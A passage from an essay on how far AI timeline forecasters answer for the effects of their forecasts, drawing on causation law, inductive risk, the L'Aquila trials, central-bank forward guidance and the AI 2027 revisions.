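Judges don't follow the principle consistently, however. If a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots the hostage, the gunman is still responsible for the death, even though the officer acted freely enough for a civil court to find him negligent. One person's responsibility doesn't have to reduce another's, so blaming the forecaster needn't excuse the investor.

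The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a different test. He thought that the more *expectable* someone's reaction is, the less it breaks the causal chain, even if the reaction is voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond* takes this to cover reactions that anyone would expect from general experience, and unusual ones that the first person had special reason to expect. The paper also explains that foresight matters because a harm nobody could have foreseen gave the first person no reason to act differently, so it would be unfair to blame them for it.

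On Feinberg's test, the forecaster is in a weaker position. If a respected expert announces that a technology will soon transform the economy, some investors will quite predictably buy shares in it. But the gunman had done something very wrong before the officer fired, and a forecaster who publishes an honest estimate has not.

Another English case is closer to the forecaster's. A man called Hughes was driving without a licence or insurance, but carefully and within the speed limit, when a driver high on heroin swerved into his path and died in the crash. The Supreme Court held that Hughes had not caused the death, because nobody could properly criticise the way he drove. A forecaster whose work nobody can properly criticise has a similar defence. But the care required depends on the activity. Just as a lorry driver has to check more than a cyclist, a forecaster who seeks an audience of a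 million has to check more than one who writes to a friend.

### One report and an investment rush

A hypothetical independent forecaster, Nadia, spends a year on a report and gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2031. The report is as accurate as anyone could have made it. Investors read it and rush to put money into AI companies. One company, hurrying to use the money before its rivals do, skips its safety tests and releases a system that shuts down hospital computers.

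Two free choices, the investors' and the company's, came between Nadia's report and the harm to the hospitals. On Hart and Honoré's view, either choice is enough to clear her. On Feinberg's, each makes the harm less to be expected but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the chance of a rush was 30% without her report and 50% with it, and a rush has a 10% chance of leading to such an accident. Her report then adds 10% of 20 percentage points, or 2 points, to the chance of an accident. The added risk is small, but the accident would be serious. If she could have estimated that risk, she should have weighed it against the good her report might do, such as persuading hospitals to back up their computers.

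Her responsibility depends on the details. If this is her third report and the first two also set off rushes, she can't say the reaction surprised her. She can still publish the report, but she has a strong reason to describe the danger in its opening paragraph and discuss it with regulators before publication.

Suppose instead that she wants the rush because she thinks the world needs AGI soon, and she tours investment conferences to cause that rush. English judges say that intended consequences are never too remote, so she should answer for the rush even if it came about in an unlikely way. But she didn't intend the accident, and she answers for it only as far as she could foresee it. Merely wishing for the rush would not be enough to make her answer for it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses a man who suggests a cruise to his rich uncle in the hope that the ship will sink. Even if it does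 sink, the man hasn't killed anyone, though he wished his uncle dead.

A forecaster's reach matters because it affects how much harm she can do and how easily she can foresee it. If Nadia posts her report on a blog with 200 readers and a celebrity unexpectedly shares it with ten million, she isn't to blame for the size of her audience. But once she knows how far the report has spread, she should correct misreadings that she could have ignored when she had 200 readers.

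Suppose she carelessly copied the wrong column of a spreadsheet, but her figure happened to be right. Her accuracy doesn't excuse her, since she risked misleading millions of people through a mistake she should have caught. An accurate forecast can also still do harm. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' example, the hospital would have missed the harm to its patients if it had checked only how well its model predicted their survival.

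A forecaster who knowingly exaggerated loses even Hart and Honoré's protection, because she can argue that readers chose for themselves only if she was candid with them. In an appeal about a man who had encouraged his victim to drink himself to death, the judges imagined a weak swimmer who swims out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him. The swimmer chooses to go, but the lie has hidden the danger from him, so his choice isn't informed. An investor who relies on an exaggerated forecast is in a similar position.

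### Whether a probability is enough

A forecaster can also be careful and candid and still be wrong. Philosophers use *inductive risk* to mean the risk of harm from being wrong when one asserts or accepts a claim on incomplete evidence. The classic argument about it is in Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should be much surer before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He wondered how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had been that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

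If a claim is true with probability *p*, accepting it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and rejecting it is a mistake with probability *p*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, one should accept the claim when *p* is above 50%. If wrongly accepting it is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, one should accept it only when 9(1 − *p*) is less than *p*, that is, when *p* is above 90%. The evidence doesn't determine how bad each mistake is. That is a value judgement, and Rudner concluded that scientists have to make such judgements as part of doing science.

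Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can state probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that people use one hypothesis in many different decisions, so the harm from being wrong about it varies. This fits AI timelines well. A student choosing a degree and a minister drafting a law lose very different things if AGI comes early. A forecaster who announces "AGI by 2030" has applied one standard of proof for both, but if she gives a 40% chance of AGI by then, each of them can apply their own.

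Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that a person may be 40% confident without having accepted any claim about her own confidence. That seems right about belief, but Nadia also has to decide when to stop checking her figure and publish it, and she should check longer if a mistake could do great harm.

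Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer in 2000. She argued that value judgements enter well before anyone states a probability, in what *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* calls "the very formulation of the evidence". Her main example was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Experts who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer raises the risk of a false alarm, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger. The probability the scientists publish therefore depends on how they classify those slides.

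Forecasters of AGI make similar choices all the time. Suppose AI systems can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and a forecaster thinks AGI will need to manage tasks that take about a year of working time, or 2,048 hours. The task length has to double seven times. If she uses only recent data, which show a doubling every four months, she gets a forecast of 28 months. If she uses the whole record, which shows a doubling every seven months, she gets 49 months. She may have good statistical reasons for preferring one set of data, but they rarely settle the choice. When they don't, it is reasonable to ask whether it would be worse to forecast AGI too early or too late.

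Douglas also argued that values may affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but that a scientist mustn't treat them as evidence. Nadia may recheck an alarming result more thoroughly because she fears a rush, as long as she also considers the harm a delay could do. She mustn't conclude that the date is later, or report a later one, because doing so would have better effects.

Giving a probability therefore fulfills much more of the duty than giving a date, because it leaves readers to apply their own values, but it doesn't fulfill all of it. Nadia should also show how the answer changes with her most debatable choices, here by printing both the 28 months and the 49. And if she knows that newspapers will quote her median as a deadline, she has to say plainly that it isn't one.

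### What the authorities told the people of L'Aquila

In L'Aquila, in central Italy, people died after officials passed on a cautious scientific judgement as a reassurance. Small earthquakes began there in December 2008 and became more frequent, with more than 100 in March 2009. According to *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018), the public was growing alarmed, partly because a local man, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting a strong earthquake from measurements of radon gas. On 30 March, after a magnitude 4.1 shock, the regional civil protection service announced that it expected no more shocks. The national service sent its scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, to meet in the city the next day.

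Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the service's deputy head, told a television interviewer that the shocks were normal for the area and that there was no danger. He also said they were a good sign because they released energy. The scientists thought a major earthquake was unlikely but said that nobody could exclude one, as Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported. At the press conference after the meeting, De Bernardinis didn't correct what he had told the interviewer.

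People in L'Aquila had a habit of leaving the house after a strong shock in case a stronger one followed, and they taught it to their children. On the night of 5 April, shocks struck at 22:48 and 00:39, but many people stayed indoors. At 3:32, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths. In October 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutors had asked for, according to Physics World. He blamed them for a superficial analysis of the risk and for going along uncritically with an official effort to calm the public. Many scientists abroad wrongly thought he had convicted them for failing to predict an earthquake. In the draft minutes of the meeting, a regional official thanked the experts for statements that would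 allow her to reassure the population, a remark Billi found especially telling, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano.

In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which they suspended. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) summarises their reasons. The judges agreed with Billi that official reassurance had led some victims to stay indoors, but held that De Bernardinis alone was at fault for it. They thought the scientists should be judged by the science of 2009, which in their view gave no good reason to believe that a series of small shocks made a large one more likely. The seismologist Francesco Mulargia called this false, saying that such a series leads to nothing serious 99 times out of 100 but is still an important warning sign.

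On 20 November 2015, Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed the six acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction (Cartlidge 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*). No final ruling held that a scientist commits a crime by failing to predict an earthquake.

The defence had made Hart and Honoré's argument, saying that the residents freely chose to stay indoors and that this choice broke the causal chain. Billi answered that the choice only seemed free, because the information behind it was incomplete and untrue. Crispi sides with critics who think Billi confused causation with fault. A statement can cause someone to act whether it is true or false, as long as the listener takes it as a good reason to act, while its truth matters to whether the speaker was at fault.

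The Court of Cassation accepted that one person's words can cause another's free act, but it required evidence in each case. Judges could start from a generalisation about how most people behave, but had to check it against the individual. The courts therefore asked of each victim whether they had heard the reassurance, whether it was the deciding reason they stayed inside, and whether they would otherwise have been outside at 3:32. This is why the appeal judges convicted De Bernardinis over 13 deaths and acquitted him over the other 16 (figures from Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*).

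Civil judges have since been harder on the earthquake's victims. In 2022 a court in L'Aquila found people who died in one collapsed building 30% at fault for going to sleep after two noticeable shocks, according to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%* (2022). Il Sussidiario's *Sentenza choc terremoto L'Aquila* reported that an appeal court rejected claims against the prime minister's office over the deaths of seven students and called the students' conduct incautious. It seems harsh to blame people for not being afraid when they had been told there was no danger.

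The case is evidence that reassurance can cause deaths, although De Bernardinis's words had no effect on the earthquake. It also bears on Jeffrey's view that scientists can state a probability and leave the rest to others. The commission's judgement that a major earthquake was unlikely but possible was defensible, but it didn't help residents who had heard only that they were safe. An expert who knows that an official is about to turn "unlikely" into "no danger" should say in public that this is wrong. The appeal judges, perhaps rightly, didn't make that a legal duty, but experts can have a moral duty to do things the criminal law doesn't require.

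No AI forecast is likely to leave evidence as clear as that in L'Aquila, which involved one city, one night, one habit that people had given up, and relatives who could testify about each victim. A court could hardly examine the case of each person who studied the wrong subject or failed to pass a law because they believed a forecast of when AGI would arrive.

### Silence and late dates

A forecaster who worries about starting a rush may be tempted to give a later date than she believes, or to give no date at all. Suppose a government needs three years to train inspectors for AI companies, and will begin once experts see at least a 20% chance of AGI within that time. Nadia believes the chance is 25% but says 10% to avoid exciting investors. The government waits, and if AGI arrives within three years, there will be no trained inspectors. Nadia has done roughly what De Bernardinis did, but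 she has less excuse because he may have believed his reassurance.

An honest forecast of a distant date can do the same damage. Forecasters need evidence for "not for decades" as well as for a short timeline, because someone may rely on either. People often treat the longer timeline as the modest, responsible thing to say, and ask for special justification only for the short one.

Silence is harder to judge because most people have no duty to publish their opinions about AI. Some do, such as a government adviser, who accepts that duty with the job. A forecaster who has changed her mind should say so if people still rely on her old figure. An employee who has seen evidence of danger hidden from outsiders also has more reason to speak than they do. A researcher who withholds a dangerous technical idea is in a different position because sharing the idea could itself cause harm.

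The effects of silence are also hard to prove. Nobody can show that the government would have trained its inspectors if Nadia had spoken. *Novus Actus and Beyond* considers whether courts should sometimes accept a weaker standard for omissions, such as proof that the defendant deprived the victim of a chance. That standard suits forecasting. If Nadia's 25% forecast would have raised the chance of a trained inspectorate from 40% to 60%, her silence lowered the public's chance of having one by 20 percentage points, whatever the government would have done.

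### Forecasting an event and planning it

Nadia only observes the AI companies, but when the head of one names a date, he is partly describing his own plans. Central banks have a similar problem because they both forecast interest rates and set them. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) separates two kinds of statement about future rates. *Delphic* guidance, named after the Greek oracle, forecasts what the bank will probably do. *Odyssean* guidance commits the bank to doing it, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, a draft by Campbell and colleagues, explains that a commitment is worth making only because the bank will later be tempted to break it.

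People should react differently to a forecast than to a promise. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, said that it expected economic conditions to justify exceptionally low rates "at least through late 2014". If that was a forecast, the Fed expected the economy to stay weak, and a cautious family might spend less. If it was a promise to keep borrowing cheap even after a recovery, the family had a reason to spend more. In a speech that March (Chicago Fed, 2012), Chicago Fed president Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper, asked which of the two it was. He didn't think a calendar date alone was the best tool. In December the Federal Reserve replaced the date with conditions about unemployment and inflation.

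OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is just as ambiguous. When Altman announced it in October 2025, he said the company might fail completely. The goal is partly a forecast, because OpenAI presumably wouldn't aim for something it thought impossible by then. It is also a plan, since the company will spend money and assign staff to meet it. But it isn't a promise in the central bank's sense, because nobody has a right to hold OpenAI to the date.

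An outsider who reads OpenAI's March 2028 date as a pure forecast will miss that OpenAI can change the outcome by changing its plans. A policymaker who only prepares for that date overlooks the option of asking the company to wait. Other forecasters can use the date as evidence of how hard OpenAI will try to meet it, but they shouldn't count it as another independent estimate.

A public target may also make a company reluctant to slow down, because its staff, investors and rivals will notice if it misses the date. OpenAI could reduce that pressure by adding conditions, as the Federal Reserve did. It could say which safety tests an automated researcher would have to pass before the company used it, and commit now to waiting if the system failed them. That promise would be fully Odyssean, because the company would be most tempted to break it in early 2028, when the system was nearly finished.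 OpenAI could also state separately how likely it thinks it is to succeed, so that readers can tell its ambition from its prediction.

### How far responsibility goes

On the most defensible account, responsibility comes in degrees. Every influential forecaster should answer for how careful and candid she was, whatever happens afterwards. She should also answer for the foreseeable effects of her forecast, in proportion to her influence. Anyone who helps to build the technology being forecast should answer fully for their own plans.

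Few people would deny that forecasters should be careful and candid, but it is hard to say how much care is enough, since forecasters of AGI have no professional body and no agreed methods. People who know how things turned out may also set the standard too high. The criminal lawyer Domenico Notaro raised a similar worry about L'Aquila in *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), arguing that if advisers must allow even for dangers that science hasn't established, they will take extreme precautions without knowing what would help. The appeal judges avoided much of this problem by asking what a competent scientist could have known at the time. Moral criticism can also be milder than a prison sentence, and should be if we want experts to keep advising the public.

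Answering for effects is more controversial. For a careful forecaster it mostly means more work, such as thinking through the likely reactions before publishing and correcting misreadings afterwards. She should also get credit for the good effects she could foresee. A defender of publication will say that this duty punishes people for being read, and that the most careful forecasters will stop publishing while the reckless ones carry on. This would be a serious objection if answering for an effect meant taking the blame for it. The duty is strongest in the rare case where more than one forecast would come true if she published it, since she can't then say she only reported the facts.

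Proportion is also difficult to measure. Nobody knows whether Nadia's report raised the chance of an accident by 0.2, 2 or 10 percentage points. But she can tell whether her last report reached two hundred people or two million, and whether any of them wrote to say they had invested because of it. That is enough for her to decide whether to spend an afternoon or a month considering the likely reactions.

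The heads of AI companies object that they don't control the outcome, because a rival would build the same system if they stopped. They may well be right, and that affects how much good stopping would do. If a rival is two months behind, a company that stops delays the system by only about two months. But a hired killer can't excuse himself by saying that the client would have found someone else. If every company in a race could use this excuse, nobody would answer for the outcome. A company that announces a date for an automated researcher and builds it by then can't claim that it only predicted the system's arrival.

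## What humility requires and whether audiences hear it

Critics often ask AI forecasters to be humbler, but they can mean different things by it. A forecaster has *wide uncertainty* if she spreads her probability over many years because the evidence doesn't favour only a few. She is *willing to revise* if she moves her estimate in either direction when the evidence changes, and tells people. She is *modest in presentation* if her titles, charts and interviews make her seem no surer than she is. A person can have one of these virtues without the others. The *AI 2027* team had wide uncertainty and revised their dates several times, but they put a single year in the title.

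Humility does not require a late forecast. Suppose one forecaster is almost certain that AGI will arrive between 2055 and 2065. Another gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2090. The second forecaster is far less certain, although her median is about 25 years earlier. Many people would still call the first one cautious, perhaps because they could carry on as before if they believed him.

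### How cautious forecasts have fared

People who expected slow progress in AI have mostly been wrong since early 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of superforecasters, AI researchers, company heads and himself with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Researchers did better but were still too slow. Company heads were too optimistic, though Todd thought only a little. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months, which is still a serious error for anyone who planned around six.

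Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In 2025 he joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organises large forecasting studies, and predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July.

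The institute had seen the same pattern in an earlier tournament, which it held in 2022 and scored in 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

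These results are less independent than they look. A single surge in AI progress makes every forecast of slow progress wrong, just as one cold winter would throw off a hundred forecasts of heating bills. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and most of them concerned tests and revenue. He and most other forecasters have so far been right to expect little effect on GDP or employment.

Accuracy about the next year also doesn't show who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made predictions around the end of 2024. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. Forecasters can also predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about how much those scores matter. The median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close, but the median forecast for three leading AI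 companies' annual revenue was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Participants also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reported slightly overestimating benchmark scores and greatly underestimating revenue.

The track records therefore show that a later date isn't automatically the safer guess, though they don't show that AGI is near. A forecaster who adds ten years to seem sensible may be making the forecast less accurate.

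### The title of *AI 2027* and the revisions

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The authors wrote in the first footnote on the page that their median was "somewhat longer" than the story's date, which was closer to their mode, but they didn't give either man's median there. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the footnote.

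On 31 December 2025 the team published a new model with later dates, and journalists reported it as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline for doom. The forecast for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and the new date for superintelligence was 2034. The article did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines.

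Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objected to similar stories in the Guardian, the Independent and several other outlets. The journalists had compared the old mode with a new figure based on median estimates, so part of the reported delay was the existing gap between the mode and the median. They had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site explained that those dates used Lifland's assumptions. Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. His most likely year had moved less and was still around 2028 or 2029, as Lifland told Daniel Filan (2026) of AXRP.

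The authors accepted some of the blame, conceding that the comparison was tricky because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They changed the website to display Kokotajlo's dates. A journalist could have read more carefully, but she would still have had trouble finding the old median to compare with the new one.

They also published a history of their medians for AGI:

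| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The delay that made headlines was small compared with the earlier changes. Kokotajlo's median moved about 40 years closer between 2018 and 2021, and Lifland's moved 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025. Anyone who had heard only about the 2025 changes would think the team kept postponing AGI.

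The dates in the last row are earlier again because of new evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their AGI medians about a year and a half closer. They now thought that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By their definition, a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using such an AI for software. The AI Futures Project's August update moved the dates slightly closer still.

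A forecaster's median can also move later without her changing her mind. The invented forecast from earlier had a median of 2029 and gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026. If that year passes without AGI, the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from 51% to (51 − 8) ÷ 92, or about 47%, and the median moves into 2030. A headline writer would still call this a delay, even though the forecaster has learned only that AGI didn't arrive in a year when she thought it probably wouldn't.

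### The model behind the forecast

In June 2025, Titotal published a criticism of the team's calculations. The team had estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of their model extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The team gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before.

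Each doubling on this curve takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. AI on this curve would therefore manage tasks of unlimited length in under four years, even if it could now manage only tasks lasting a billionth of a second. titotal thought such a curve needed strong evidence and that the team had offered very little. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fitted the past record, to show how weakly it constrains the future. Their dates for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

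In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project acknowledged several mistakes. It had paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each. Fixing the problems they had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved this version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's assumptions, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team also apologised for a widely shared graph whose curve hadn't come from the model.

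But they kept the accelerating curve, and now thought it deserved more weight. They argued that the trend has to steepen eventually, because an AI that is better than people at everything can do any task a person can, however long the task. They also argued that everyone has to rely on some timeline. A student who ignores AGI when deciding whether to go to law school is in effect assuming it is far away.

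The law school example shows that people need an estimate, but it doesn't show that a complicated model gives them a better one. A correction of 27 months is very large for a model that had put the event 28 months away. Lifland had allowed for such errors to some extent, since his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's, partly because he suspected the model contained mistakes. That was sensible humility, but someone who saw only the graph wouldn't have known about it. The team later added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

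The scenario has held up better than the model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a well-known coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. They rejected a simple average of all the predictions, which would have given a more flattering 75%, because nearly half the predictions were about computing power. They graded their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet for others to check. By August 2026 they put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Todd counted the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

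### Forecasts that nobody can score

A good record of forecasting revenue and benchmarks may be weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate a risk from past cases, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. There are no past cases of human extinction by AI, and there is no accepted theory of how it would happen. Forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought putting a number on that judgement made it look more reliable than it was.

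Scoring doesn't help much with very rare events. If the real chance of a disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, her estimate is ten times too high, but it worsens her expected Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave the 0.38% chance of extinction that Véliz cited, while the median AI expert said 3%. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion. When the institute later scored the short-term questions, it found little connection between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about the long term.

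Narayanan and Kapoor still recommended policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and they opposed restricting AI development because they thought it would make matters worse. But even when a government declines to estimate the risk, its decisions imply an estimate. If it turns down a £1 billion measure that would certainly prevent a £1 trillion disaster, it is acting as if the chance of that disaster were below one in 1,000. Their argument is also weaker against AI timelines, because people can check a good deal of evidence about the pace of AI before AGI arrives.

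In the Financial Times in September 2026, Tim Harford raised the same difficulty about Tetlock's method of scoring forecasts. He noted that setting a deadline and waiting isn't a satisfactory test if the event is everyone's death. He described a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Forecasts of smaller disasters can be scored because people would survive to check them, and a forecaster's record on these might be some guide to its accuracy on larger ones. The record might also be misleading if an AI takeover would come about differently from an ordinary accident.

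Harford also doubted that accuracy is enough. He recalled a mainframe maker that carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want. The company might have got the total right, but it hadn't thought seriously about whether people would use that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. In the same way, a forecaster could name the right year for AGI and still leave a government unprepared for the kind of AI that arrived.

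### What people hear

Even a well-made probability can mislead people who aren't used to reading one. Suppose a forecast gives a candidate 52% of a two-way vote, with a typical error of 2 percentage points. She then has about an 84% chance of winning, which those readers might mistake for a predicted landslide even though the race is close.

Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested the effect in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). They showed 4,151 American adults forecasts of a hypothetical election. People who saw a candidate's chance of winning were more confident about the result than people who saw her expected share of the vote, and some confused the two figures. In a second experiment, participants played an election game in which voting cost them a little money. They voted less often when the stated chance of winning was further from 50%, but forecasts of vote share had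 no clear effect. A game played for small sums is very different from a real election, but the results suggest that presenting the same forecast as a chance of winning rather than a vote share can change what people do.

Forecasters sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) studied this in five experiments with 5,780 participants, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, given as a single number, with a numerical range, or with a vaguer statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but the range reduced their trust in the number only slightly, while the verbal statement reduced it more.

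This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a range, though an unemployment rate is much better understood than AGI. Official statisticians can usually give a narrow range, while an honest range for AGI may cover several decades. These experiments don't show whether readers would trust a forecaster who said "between 2027 and 2060".

Giving a precise date also risks damaging trust. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. That estimate implied about an 80% chance that people would look back on the title as a failed prediction.

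How much trust Kokotajlo should lose depends on what people thought he had said. Suppose a reader is equally inclined to believe him and a sceptic who gives AGI a 5% chance by the end of 2027. If 2027 ends without AGI and she knew he had given it a 20% chance, her confidence in him should fall only from 50% to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46%. If she thought he had given it a 90% chance, her confidence should fall to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.95), or about 10%, with most of that drop due to her misunderstanding.

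The loss may spread to other people's warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas with more false alarms, presumably because people there had learned to ignore the sirens. Tornado warnings are frequent and local, so the comparison is rough. Still, a legislator who remembers 2027 as the year nothing happened may not listen carefully to a better-supported warning in 2031.

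### Planning for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should plan for both short and long timelines rather than choose between them. His median estimate for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it takes between three and 100 years. He points out that even Kokotajlo, whom many people associate with a single early year, has given a range for AGI from 2027 to after 2050.

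Ord split one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by American presidential term. On that forecast, AGI had a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. An official who prepared only for the most likely term would be unprepared in almost two cases out of three.

Ord argues that uncertainty doesn't entitle a minister to pick whichever date suits him. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk because an eruption probably won't happen. Governments also can't wait for the experts to agree, since the experts may not agree until the technology has arrived.

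Wide uncertainty also makes slow projects more attractive than many people in AI safety assume. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, counting the time to write and publish it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. This is a good answer to the people Holly Elmore met who had dropped useful projects because they treated a median forecast as a deadline.

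Some people accept Ord's range but still think most work should prepare for the early dates, because fewer people are ready for them and the danger may be greater. With a one-in-five chance of early arrival, work that helps only in that case has to do more than four times as much good if arrival is early as slower work would do if it is late to be the better choice. That is possible, and Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival.

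### Making a forecast hard to misread

A forecaster should start by defining the event. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make the term more precise before anyone could test the prediction. The author credited Anthropic for making a prediction, put its chance of coming true at about 6%, and wished the company had also predicted some earlier milestones. The definition should also include what the forecaster assumes about politics. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it hadn't been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. It decided that its dates would from then on assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who missed that condition could easily take the dates for a prediction that governments won't act.

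She should then give a range in numbers, starting with the median. For example, she could say that AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030, a one-in-ten chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a one-in-ten chance of taking until after 2050. For conversation, Ord suggests saying more simply that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

Lifland has defended building a story around the mode, the single most likely year, as long as the date isn't extreme and the authors are open about it. That seems fair for the story, because a scenario has to happen in some year. It is a weaker defence of putting that year in the title, since it may have less than a one-in-four chance of being right. The team could have named the scenario after its subject and printed both authors' medians underneath.

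Each time a forecaster revises a forecast, she should record the old and new medians for the same event and say whether the change came from new evidence, a corrected mistake or the passing of time. Kokotajlo and Lifland do much of this in their history of their medians, but it would have been more useful if they had published it before the headlines.

When the press misreports a forecast, an influential forecaster should correct the error quickly and contact the outlets, because few of their readers will see her blog. The AI Futures Project published its correction on 27 January, almost four weeks after releasing the new model. It could have prevented much of the confusion by stating at the top of the December announcement that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to late 2030.

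## What forecasters with a stake should disclose

A reader can know exactly what a forecaster believes and still not know what the forecaster gains by being believed. Nearly everyone who makes public forecasts about AI has something to gain or lose, such as shares, a salary, donations or an audience.

### Who gains from which forecast

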